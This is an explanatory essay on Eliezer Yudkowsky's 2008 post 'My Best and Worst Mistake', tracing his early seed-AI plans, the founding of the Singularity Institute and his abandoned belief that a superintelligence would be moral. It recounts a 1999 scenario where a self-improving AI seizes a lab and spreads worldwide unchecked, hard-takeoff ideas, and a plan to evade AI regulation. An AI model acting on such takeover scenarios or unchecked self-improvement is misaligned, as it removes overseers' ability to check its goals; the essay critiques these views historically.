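# Yudkowsky's "My Best and Worst Mistake": the early reasoning behind the Singularity Institute and the 2008 verdict on it

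## The post and the plans it looks back on

"My Best and Worst Mistake" is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, who published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 16 September 2008. It is about his belief, held from about 1996 to 2001, that intelligence has no simple mathematics and that people who want to build an intelligent machine should not yet define the word. By 2008 he thought this was false. He also thought it had led him to read a great deal of neuroanatomy, cognitive psychology and evolutionary biology, because he expected no simple answer and so had no reason to stop at the first bright idea. But leaving intelligence undefined also made it easy to reason about badly, and he had done so. He therefore counted the belief among both the best and the worst mistakes of his life.

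Yudkowsky had just turned 29 and was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded eight years earlier. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The economist Robin Hanson had started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two months after the post, Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating on the blog how suddenly AI might overtake people. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

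The post is the second of twelve in a series about Yudkowsky's own intellectual history. In the online collection, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), he says the series is meant as a last illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", with himself as the example. He had posted *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) the day before, on 15 September. MIRI reprinted the series with small changes in the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). In the book text, available online as Read the Sequences' *My Best and Worst Mistake*, "yesterday" became "last chapter" and "on this blog" became "in this book", though a mention of writing on Overcoming Bias remains.

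The book also drops the original's last words, "To be continued". They mattered on the blog because the post ends just as the young Yudkowsky steps "onto a loaded trap", without explaining what the trap was. According to the neighboring essays, it was his conclusion that a superintelligence would be moral. The post also doesn't mention the Institute or its plans. The evidence for both is what Yudkowsky wrote at the time, on mailing lists and in long web documents.

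In the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky labels his past selves by year, as Eliezer1996 or Eliezer2000, and writes about them almost as if they were other people. He has also told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He often uses "the Singularity" for what he elsewhere calls an "intelligence explosion", a process the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again.

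In his earlier essay *My Childhood Death Spiral* (book text, Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky recalls that Eliezer1996 met this idea at 16 or 17 and immediately decided to spend his life bringing it about. Until then, he had planned to work on nanotechnology, an ambition he had formed at 11. He later called his state of mind an affective death spiral, a loop in which liking an idea makes a person believe more good things about it, which makes the person like it more.

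### Seed AI and "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky announced the first technical plan in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998) on 7 September 1998, four days before his nineteenth birthday. The plan was a 210-kilobyte web document, about half complete, and its alternative titles included "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence". He credited the transhumanist philosopher Max More with provoking it by doubting that a human-level AI would lead to a far more intelligent one.

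Yudkowsky's answer was the seed AI. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice he sent to the Foresight Institute, a technology organization, defines it as an AI "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". The seed starts out less intelligent than a person. It improves its own design, and the improved version is a better designer, so it can find changes that the earlier version would have missed. People only have to build an AI that can take over the job of building a superhuman mind.

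Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *>H: The next 100 months* (1999) shows how fast he hoped this would go, setting out his preferred future hour by hour. It places the Singularity in 2008, the year he actually wrote the retrospective. On 8 January a seed AI starts running on the world's donated spare computing power. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it begins rewriting itself wholesale, an hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has reached the whole planet. The tone is playful, but the schedule has no step at which anyone checks the AI's goals.

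"The Plan to Singularity" is the serious version, a document of about 400 kilobytes on technology, money, publicity and politics. Yudkowsky made it public on 1 January 2000 in a message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The message gives 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon", but in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) itself he called 2005 preferable.

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any one project with a realistic budget to build, and he criticized earlier AI researchers for betting on a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. So he wanted volunteers to develop the core design, Aicore, as open-source software, as programmers around the world had done with the Linux operating system. Other people would then write modules for particular subjects. A company might add one for cash-flow analysis, with data structures for the subject and small routines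 to detect simple facts about it. Aicore would supply the general skills of planning and prediction.

The first commercial use was to be the modest one of finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. Yudkowsky argued that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer is like a blind painter working pixel by pixel, and a machine built to perceive code should have the advantage. He thought that information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States. Savings there would pay for an AI industry, which would bring in more programmers and computing power. Meanwhile, the software would get better at working on programs, the skill a seed AI most needs. His model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb and had some success in game-playing and chip design.

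A nonprofit called the Singularity Institute would pay for the early work. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with two programmers, including himself. If governments regulated AI research, he thought the project should be ready to resist or evade the rules, move to Australia or China, and in the worst case go underground.

The plan was detailed in its strategy but had very little engineering behind it. Yudkowsky admitted that the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea", and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware" over Flare, the new programming language that later stages depended on. He had worked backwards from the seed AI at the end, including each stage because the next one needed it. The plan contains little evidence on whether anyone could build the early stages.

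### Why it had to be fast

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared another technology, nanotechnology. He meant the kind the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous, in which machines that can copy themselves build things molecule by molecule. He expected armies to race to develop it and then use it. He forecast that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world unless someone intervened.

He made the case using what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, the date at which a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on the list came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or a little earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040. On these figures the dangerous technology, nanotechnology, would arrive about ten years before AI. Software seemed cheap to fund and easy to speed up,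 so a determined effort might close that gap, but nobody could hope to bring uploading forward by thirty years. This reasoning led to the target of 2005 to 2010 for AI.

The reasoning behind the dates used a rule for choosing between actions: multiply the value of each possible future by its probability under the action, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while a second gives 20% and 45%. If all other futures have zero value, the second action is better whenever the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. A war that might end all life on Earth is easily that bad, so it can be right to accept a lower chance of success to reduce the chance of disaster.

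Yudkowsky said he had never done such sums. He wrote that any thinking mathematics could capture was "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence", and he used the formula only as a source of rules of thumb. That remark is good evidence that he remembered his old belief correctly in the 2008 post.

His rule of thumb was to put survival before everything else. "I don't think we can afford to be picky", he wrote about the kind of Singularity. Someone who expects any superintelligence to turn out moral also has little reason to be picky. Putting survival first also led him to oppose any attempt by supporters of uploading to sabotage AI projects, because a quarrel between the two camps would only make war more likely.

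The argument works if nanotechnology was due first and was that deadly, but neither premise had much support. Yudkowsky called the dates "best guesses" and didn't say where most of them came from, and he conceded that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He singled out this danger because he thought nuclear war would probably set humanity back ten to fifty years without ending it. In a comment on *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), the essay that followed the post, he confirmed that neither nuclear nor robotic weapons had struck him as likely to kill everyone. 2010 passed without either the nanotech weapons or the AI.

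### The Institute and its change of plan

In May 2000 Yudkowsky released version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a rewrite. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", he told a mailing list in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000). On 27 July he founded the Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins). According to the Timelines chronology, its stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have goals that are good for people, a concern that grew in his writing over the next year.

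The Institute had no programming team. A few days after the founding, in *Research Fellowship rules?* (2000), Yudkowsky asked a mailing list how to do the paperwork for his own fellowship and mentioned that a coding project "won't be for a while yet". But he was confident about the goal. When the artist Natasha Vita-More asked that autumn whether the Institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to exercise a belief system, he replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted the exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* and added only that someone else was handling the conferences and publicity.

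By then the January plan was already out of date. On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete and explained why in a note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity*. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough to build one with fewer resources, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. The Institute did not intend to work by open-source methods. A private research team would take a seed AI through three stages, with the old strategy as a fallback. The plan is therefore good evidence of the thinking that produced the Institute, and of the fear behind it, but the Institute never adopted the plan as its program.

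*Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) answers a reader who asked why the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky's main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He argued that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain needs vast numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip does in sequence. Nanotechnology was also advancing faster than he had expected. His range of possible dates still extended to 2020.

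One part of the old plan did go ahead publicly. In late July 2001 the Institute launched the Flare project and, as Yudkowsky reported in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), put the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Flare was to be an "annotative" language. Programs, data and ideally a program's running state would all be XML, a text format of nested labeled elements. A programmer could attach a new note to any element without breaking what was already there. The Singularity Institute (2001) wanted this so that an AI could inspect and tinker with its own code. When it published its overview of the project, it had no code and hoped to start writing it in late August. It also expected to start its AI prototype in Python, an existing language, because Flare would probably not be ready. The Institute canceled Flare in 2003.

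Yudkowsky insisted that progress on the AI itself did not depend on the language. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message of 5 August 2001, he listed what the builders would have to achieve. First, the parts must work separately. Then they must work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers choose beforehand, debugging general machinery until it produces that thought. After that, the work splits into forming concepts, combining them into thoughts, and getting one thought to trigger another.

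His running example used billiard balls. The programmers write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, then "three sets of four billiard balls", and then "number". Next they delete "three" and put the AI in a simulated world where that concept would be useful, to see whether it can form the concept unaided. He guessed that people could teach the system tic-tac-toe somewhere in the middle of this process.

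These milestones made up most of the first stage, in which the AI would work toward general intelligence and change its own code without understanding it. In the second stage, it would understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the last, its skills would rise to human level and beyond. He used "hard takeoff" for an ascent that needs no significant human help and continues until the AI is well past human intelligence. He wrote that the builders should have finished the work on Friendly AI before a hard takeoff began, and that if they had not, they must at least have given the AI the goal of keeping its ascent controlled.

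He could not say when that would be. In planning the work, he thought it prudent to assume that humanlike intelligence would come late and only after a great deal of labor, but for safety he assumed that a takeoff might begin in the first stage. He believed he knew enough to cause a takeoff but did not know which parts of a mind it required, so he could not rule out that it would begin before the programmers had built every part.

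## The early view: no definition of intelligence, and a moral superintelligence

Yudkowsky planned to build a mind without precisely defining what a mind was, because he thought that trying to define it did more harm than good. He gives his reasons in the 2008 post, and they were respectable.

Yudkowsky had seen AI researchers define intelligence as something they already knew how to build. One would say that intelligence is logical reasoning, write a crude theorem-prover, and announce an intelligent machine. Another would define it as the ability to withdraw a conclusion when it no longer applies, and write a program that did that. Yudkowsky called this a bait-and-switch, because the researchers had picked out something that accompanies intelligence, then pursued their own definition and forgot what they had wanted.

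He also thought the field suffered from "physics envy". Researchers who insisted on simple, elegant mathematics were limited to toy problems, so he concluded that no equation neat enough to write down would describe real intelligence. Academic AI had promised so much and delivered so little that he mostly wrote it off as dead.

Yudkowsky also didn't need a definition of intelligence to prove that he had succeeded. He wanted a mind that could build nanotechnology or take stars apart for raw material, and nobody would dispute that such a mind was intelligent. In a December 1999 message, he set the target so far above human ability that the AI itself would be the better judge of its intelligence. That is a fair answer to how he would recognize the finished AI, but it is less help to a programmer trying to tell which of two half-built designs is closer to it.

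The strongest form of this view is clearest in a slightly later paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), published in 2007. In its opening paragraph, Yudkowsky denied that intelligence expresses "a simple principle". He described it as a large system of specialized, interdependent parts, and compared the parts to the heart. The heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body but doesn't chase prey itself, and a hunter who loses it dies rather than becoming slightly worse at hunting.

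He argued for this from evolution, which has no preference for simple designs. Evolution also explains why people look for intelligence in the wrong place. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complicated machinery of this kind therefore has to become nearly universal in a species before it is much use, and people differ only in a thin layer on top of it. AI researchers, he wrote, should look for the complexity that separates a human from an amoeba. On that view, a definition based on the differences between clever and less clever people would leave out most of that complexity.

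Physicists hope to discover the bottom layer of things, but AI programmers already know theirs, which is ones and zeroes. That doesn't tell them how to build an AI, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. Yudkowsky thought the search for one key idea had also led researchers to waste good tools. They treated Lenat's Eurisko as a failed or rival theory, so hardly anyone reused its self-modifying rules of thumb.

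All this is a good argument against expecting one mechanism to do everything, but a weaker one against a short law describing what all the mechanisms are for. Eliezer2000 had already made an exception for one such law, Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far evidence should move a belief. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The theorem fits on one line and applies to evidence about anything. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that this exception might have made him suspect the whole generalization, and it should have.

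Yudkowsky was also less strict about definitions than he later remembered. He defined intelligence when pressed, but didn't hold his own arguments to the definition. On 3 December 1996 he told a mailing list that he had a "technical definition" of smartness, based on what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. Two days later a critic objected that there are only separate skills for separate problems. Yudkowsky answered that one system is smarter than another if it solves more problems or solves them more elegantly. He claimed precision only for the kind of smartness involved in rotating mental pictures, and said that the vaguer kinds were still useful.

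### From intelligence to morality

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, in the text at Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents told him experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. They used this to end arguments, including one about the truth of Judaism. He decided that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. If they said it had nothing to do with being a good person, he could reply that goodness has something to do with self-awareness, and that it takes intelligence to model oneself. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking. And nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that puzzle, two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.)

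Then someone asked Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence isn't wisdom. He had heard this objection before and took it for denial. He reasoned that ethics takes intelligence, so more intelligence should mean better ethics, and a superintelligence would have "supermorality". In a December 2004 message, before the 2008 essays, he traced his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences partly to his parents.

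The chimpanzee is evidence that a mind needs some intelligence to have ethics at all, but this doesn't mean that more intelligence keeps adding more ethics. Similarly, reading takes eyesight, but sharper eyesight doesn't make people better read. The inference has some merit for humans, because most people start with roughly similar concerns and may serve them better by thinking harder. A machine need not start with those concerns, and the young Yudkowsky gave no reason here to think it would acquire them.

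### The argument of 1997

Eliezer1997 tried to go beyond intuition and prove that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do, even for someone with no idea what morality was. Yudkowsky reconstructs the attempt in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays.

Yudkowsky originally argued that a person can always act as if life has a meaning. If life has none, all outcomes are worth the same, so this possibility adds the same amount to every option in an expected utility calculation and doesn't affect which option is best. Philosophers have failed to discover that meaning in 2,500 years, so he thought the problem was probably too hard for humans. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence, which could solve it.

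The cancellation is valid. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that life has meaning and that, if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 50 more than not building one. If life has no meaning, the two choices are worth the same, so the expected advantage of building is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. If the chance of meaning is only one in a thousand, the advantage falls to 0.05 but is still positive.

If building is instead worth 50 *less*, the sum becomes 0.1 × (−50) = −5, and the same reasoning favors not building the machine. The meaningless case drops out of both calculations, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. In 2008 Yudkowsky noticed a related confusion: in 1997 he had thought of utility as a kind of stuff that a meaningless world would lack. But the meaningless case would cancel equally well if every outcome in it were worth 100, because only differences in utility matter.

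By this account, Eliezer1997 thought building a superintelligence would be good because he assumed, without ever thinking to state it, that discovering what is right moves any mind to do it. On that assumption, a superintelligence that found the meaning of life would set about fulfilling it, so building one looked like an excellent idea. But if the assumption is false, the machine might learn the answer and do something else.

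Yudkowsky had an answer for people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that they meant either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case there was nothing wrong with building the machine. He left out what most of them presumably meant, that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine might do it anyway.

While Yudkowsky was still using the argument, a reader pointed out another gap in it. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, noted that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities, because some things may have value for one person and not for another. An AI might be correct to value breaking Fabulich down for spare parts, and Fabulich would be equally correct to object. This case does not cancel out of the calculation. If it has a probability of 0.3 in the example above, and building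 is worth 50 less to the person deciding, it contributes −15, which brings the total to −10 even with the +5 from objective meaning.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had since separated the AI's goal system from objective morality. The AI would assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This assumption may be enough to get the AI to choose, but it gives Fabulich no reason to want the AI built.

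Eliezer1997 had also heard the standard objection that an "ought" can't come from pure logic, because it can only come from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause would need an earlier cause. This casts some doubt on the objection, but it doesn't show how to get an "ought" from logic. He then grouped morality with consciousness and existence as "hard problems" beyond human ability, perhaps involving unknown physics, and each failure to understand something gave him another reason to build a superintelligence.

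### What he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky reconstructed all this from memory. He warned that memory is fallible and asked readers not to make him look at his old writings, because it was too painful. Many of those writings survive and match his retelling on most points.

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) does contain the cancellation argument. It gives a "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless and says that this possibility cancels out when deciding where to put one's effort. But in a letter of 5 February 1997, Yudkowsky argued rather differently that if everything turns out to be meaningless, people can kill themselves at leisure, whereas anyone who does so early may have made a stupid mistake. This argument for keeping options open is better than the cancellation argument, and it also favors caution about superintelligence, since extinction closes every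 option. In the same letter he tied ethics to consciousness and to the First Cause, much as in the retelling, and put the chance of engineering an objective goal at 20% to 70%.

Three days later, in *The Religion of Arbitrary Value*, Yudkowsky (1997) proposed testing whether a belief is circular by giving it up and seeing whether any reasoning leads back to it. He thought "Pleasure is valuable" failed this test because the belief came only from evolution. He believed he could justify pursuing the Singularity to someone who started without that goal, and so presumably to a machine that started with no goals.

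Yudkowsky wrote out that derivation in a letter of 24 February 1999 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined an AI with a blank slate and two propositions, one that some goal has a nonzero value and the other that all goals have a value of zero. The second cancels out, so the AI can act as if the first is true. But he specified only that the goal's value wasn't zero, so it could be negative. He even wrote that an AI reasoning this way would assign a "probably but not necessarily positive" value to an instruction to make humans happy.

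Bostrom had suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, which they could revise if they discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky said he could accept that outcome but would much prefer an AI that started with no imposed goals, because a conflict between imposed goals and the goals it worked out for itself might drive it insane. By September 2000, he wanted the AI to have default goals in case there was no meaning of life to find.

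The letters complicate the 2008 account of the hidden premise. In *Sites*, a November 1996 announcement of two web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. His letter of 3 December explains that most goals serve other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue, but the Meaning of Life would be a goal that justifies itself. "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would question all their goals and so form the idea of such a Meaning. Until they found it, they could adopt his interim goal, "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

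Yudkowsky wrote that whether a Power would be ethical depended on whether the Meaning could override its built-in goals. This was half of the premise, stated as a condition. A few lines later he dropped the condition and assured readers that the Powers would be ethical and wouldn't kill anyone. Within the week, Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, asked Yudkowsky how he could know nothing about the Meaning and still assume that a Power that found it would be ethical.

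*Singularity Analysis* even argues for the half about motivation. Yudkowsky reasoned that moral questions are questions of truth, and that truths survive better than lies in a mind that keeps redesigning itself. Goals with reasons behind them should therefore outlast goals that programmers impose. He gave an 85% chance that this becomes certain beyond some level of intelligence. He also admitted that he had called the Powers ethical without "the faintest idea" of what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might require turning humanity into spare atoms. So by 1998 he still assumed that the goal that prevails in every superintelligence would be morally good, but no longer that it would be good for people.

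### What a definition would have caught

Yudkowsky's argument relied on two meanings of "right". If the word means whatever moves every mind that understands it, then a superintelligence will do right by definition, but there may be no such thing, and if there is, it may have nothing to do with what people call right. If the word has its ordinary meaning, then killing everyone is wrong, but a mind could know that and do it anyway. The argument needs the first meaning to show that a superintelligence would do what is right, and the second to give people a reason to welcome it. As long as Yudkowsky left the word undefined, he could switch meanings without noticing.

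The word "intelligence" caused similar trouble. By Yudkowsky's definition of 5 December 1996, a smarter system solves more problems, but the definition doesn't specify which problems the system will choose to solve. If he had applied it when he inferred morality from intelligence, he would have seen that a step was missing.

His critics asked for definitions. One told him that "self-justifying" was an empty term, because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky replied that some sentences refer to themselves and others don't, which is a good answer to the charge that the idea makes no sense. But his example of something self-justifying was the reason anything exists, and he didn't know what that reason was either. Later that month another critic quoted his proposal to give AIs "ethics instead of emotion" and asked what the difference was. Yudkowsky said he had already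 posted many kilobytes on the subject and that repeating himself wouldn't help.

In 2008 he explained that he had seen no need to define "meaning" rigorously because he thought he had proved that the meaningless case could be ignored, and that he already had a reason for not defining "intelligence".

Yet Yudkowsky's own mind was a counterexample to the hidden premise, because he could see that a goal was justified and still not want to pursue it. On 9 February 1997 he sent the list a scrap of program code in which every goal had one slot for its value and another for its justification. He said that his mind was tuned to follow the values and that he tried to make it follow the justifications instead. He often found that a highly justified goal had a negative value "for no real reason". He may have expected a machine without evolved emotions to be free of this conflict, but then its good behavior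 would depend on how people had designed it, and intelligence alone would not guarantee it.

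## The 2008 verdict: useful study, low standards

In the text at Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains why his old view of intelligence was one of his best mistakes. He sets aside the conclusions he drew from it and considers only how it made him behave.

Yudkowsky believed that academic AI was sick and that the answers would come from healthier fields, so he studied the cognitive sciences. He also believed that intelligence had no simple explanation and that a mind missing a single piece might do nothing interesting, so he treated each bright idea as one piece of a large puzzle and kept looking. Because he thought it was too early to define intelligence, he studied the subject for years before proposing a system of his own.

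That last claim is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. By September 1998, about two years after he took up the subject, he had published a long design for a seed AI, and in May 2000 he announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. Dismissing academic AI also limited what he learned. He admits that he read too few AI books, and the wrong ones, and so missed "the math that wasn't fake".

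Yudkowsky counts the belief among his worst mistakes because "informal" can be another way of saying "held to low standards". He had excused himself from defining intelligence and several other terms, so he accepted sloppy arguments that exact definitions would have ruled out.

Yudkowsky doesn't think he should have defined "right" straight away. People who know nothing of atoms and molecules can't define fire, and they do better to call it "that orangey-bright thing". The phrase is good enough for pointing at a fire and finding out what puts it out. But anyone who concludes that only orange, bright things can burn them could be burned by methanol, whose flame is almost invisible in daylight. Yudkowsky's rule is to use such terms while learning more, but to draw no firm conclusions from them. He broke it in 1997, when he argued from an undefined "right" that people should build a superintelligence.

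A later reader asked whether this rule also undercut the Institute's warnings about AI, which rest on informal arguments too. The rule does limit how sure anyone can be of those warnings, but it takes less proof to justify holding off on an AI that may be unsafe than to justify building it.

### Actions and reasons

The moral Yudkowsky drew is that what people actually do "screens off" their clever reason for doing it. The term comes from probability theory. One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, the second tells you nothing more about the outcome:

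P(outcome | action, reason) = P(outcome | action)

Suppose two students, Ruth and Tom, read the same ten books about the brain with the same care. Ruth reads them because she thinks AI research is dead, and Tom because he wants to know everything relevant to minds. If 90% of people who read the books that carefully can afterward explain what the cerebellum does, Ruth and Tom each have a 90% chance of being able to explain it. Ruth's bad reason doesn't lower her chance, so the formula holds.

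Then a friend offers each of them a textbook on the mathematics of AI. Tom reads it, but Ruth doesn't, because she still thinks the field is dead. Someone who knew their reasons could have predicted this, and might have put the chance of learning the mathematics within five years at 70% for Tom and 10% for Ruth, even though they had read exactly the same books until then. The formula fails for this outcome. It would work if we counted every later choice as part of the action, but then it wouldn't help people decide what to do today. They haven't made those choices yet, and their reasons are among the best clues to what they will choose.

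Yudkowsky is like Ruth in this story. He still held his reason for reading neuroanatomy after he had finished the reading, and for the same reason he felt free to plan a superintelligence in terms he hadn't defined.

The moral is more useful as advice about which arguments to trust. Yudkowsky contrasts a clever argument for studying many sciences with a clever argument for not reading all those books. If both arguments turn out to be stupid, the person who followed the first is still better off. Later that month he suggested that people look at their actions as brute facts, without the justifications. His reading a great deal of biology passes that test easily, but it rules out his plan to release a self-improving machine without checking its goals.

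### Luck, temperament and schooling

Yudkowsky conceded that he had often done the right thing for the wrong reason. He attributed this to the anthropic principle, since readers probably wouldn't be hearing from him if he had run into a true dead end. A reader called Allan replied that this was a selection effect, because Allan's existence didn't depend on Yudkowsky's intellectual development. Under either name, it weakens the case for the belief. If a hundred teenagers had written off AI and read widely instead, and ninety-five had got nowhere, the blog's readers would still have heard from one of the other five.

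Another commenter doubted that the belief had caused the reading. The commenter argued that many intellectuals find it hard to stay on one topic and will take a weak excuse to try a new field, so Yudkowsky's personality probably explained his history. If so, the belief hardly deserves to be called a "best" mistake, because he would have read the same books without it. Yudkowsky replied that his younger self would have dismissed extreme specialization as a product of bad incentives in universities. He said this was a lucky error for someone who didn't yet know what to specialize in, but still an error, because nobody can explore shallowly forever. His reply explains why wide reading suited him, but it doesn't dispute the commenter's point, and he may have been looking for an excuse to read widely anyway.

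People also tend to say that their mistakes turned out for the best, because it is painful to admit that they are worse off. The commenter who raised this proposed checking whether the person was just as content before recognizing the mistake. For example, Fred practices law for five years and says he is happy with his choice. Then he moves to a corporation and says that law was a mistake, but that he's happy with how things have turned out. His contentment now is weak evidence that things turned out well, because he was just as content before. Judging by the confidence of Yudkowsky's messages from around 1999, he probably would have said then that he was pleased with how things had gone, so his satisfaction in 2008 should be discounted somewhat. In his favor, he also called the belief one of his worst mistakes.

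Michael Vassar, another commenter, was less positive about his own errors. He was glad someone like him had made them, because his social circle had learned from them, but he wished it had been someone else.

The commenter who told the story of Fred also asked whether Yudkowsky, who taught himself, would have been better off at a university. A good department of AI or statistics would have introduced him to people using Bayesian methods. This is the most damaging objection, because he may have had this better option at the time. Yudkowsky came close to agreeing later that month in *The Level Above Mine*, where he worried that he had "wasted too much youth on non-mathy ideas" when he could have been studying mathematics full-time. One reader of that essay recalled people on a mailing list urging Yudkowsky, around 1999 or 2000, to go to college or enroll in a graduate program in AI.

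The mathematics was already available in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published in 1988. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that when he eventually studied the book, he could imagine how much time he would have wasted on ad hoc systems without it. He thought this kind of precision could save whole careers.

He also credits neuroanatomy with teaching him to expect a mind to have parts like the visual cortex and the cerebellum, while AI researchers tended to expect a "stock-market trading module". His plan of January 2000 only partly supports this. He modeled its "codic cortex" on the visual cortex, but he also wanted companies to add a module for cash-flow analysis.

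Studying the brain, the work Yudkowsky was proudest of, improved his idea of human minds but also made it hard for him to stop using them as his starting point for machines, which he was still doing as late as 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays, a reader named Emil Gilliam noticed in the draft of "Levels of Organization" that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked much like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers because they couldn't understand it while they were building it. In 2008 he called this an excuse. He wrote that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight, and that those who understand it can build the machine in almost any shape.

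### How the early view fell

By Yudkowsky's account, the trouble began in 2000, when he asked what an AI should do if life turned out to be meaningless. He could easily have dismissed the question, since on his premises nothing would then be right, including respecting people's wishes. But he was a perfectionist, and he felt that someone like Brian Atkins, who was helping him out of altruism, should never have cause to regret it. So he began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, and for the first time he had to think about the details.

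In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that this backup gave him a line of retreat. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong about morality, and then a 20% chance, without feeling that the world was lost. But apart from dropping the open-source project, he hardly changed his plans. He still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money. Because his doubts grew in small steps, he had time after each step to find a new justification for the same strategy.

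It is reasonable to move a probability in small steps when the evidence arrives in small steps. Yudkowsky's mistake was to keep the same plan as the probability rose. By the rule he had used in 2000 to compare futures, even a 10% chance that the machine would kill everyone could justify a long delay, unless delay was even more dangerous, which he could believe because he feared nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2001) worked out the backup at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Institute launched on 15 June. He compared the task to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will cross it, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, designers were to assume that an AI might reach superintelligence within hours, that it would have its own nanotechnology, that there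 would be no second chance, and that its programmers would make "fundamental philosophical errors".

He was much less confident here than in 1997. He also wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, so his later description of his 2001 work on Friendly AI as a "contingency plan" makes it sound more casual than it was. He was also more careful with vague terms. He summed up Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that this was meant to make sense to people and not to an early AI. The work was still a precaution, though. He argued that designers should prefer an AI they knew to be Friendly over one they were unsure of, and he didn't yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

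He found this out from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, because natural selection works by blind trial in the world and intelligence works by looking ahead. The story added a third case, a physical effect across time that forced a certain event to happen, and therefore forced whatever had to happen before it. The effect didn't think or evolve, but like the other two it restricted the future to a narrow part of what was possible. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process. For example, very few of the countless ways to put together the parts of a car produce one that drives, but an engineer reliably ends up with one of them.

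AI researchers had long described intelligence as achieving goals, but the word "goal" had let Yudkowsky keep picturing something like a person, who might be wise enough to choose better goals or realize that the programmers had meant something else. Nobody expects a physical effect to do either. He now pictured an AI as a model that links possible actions to their outcomes, combined with a utility function that scores each outcome. Programmers could put in any scores, and the machine would steer toward whatever scored highest. In 1997 he had assumed that a more intelligent machine would revise its goals to match what is right, but nothing in this picture makes it revise its scores that way.

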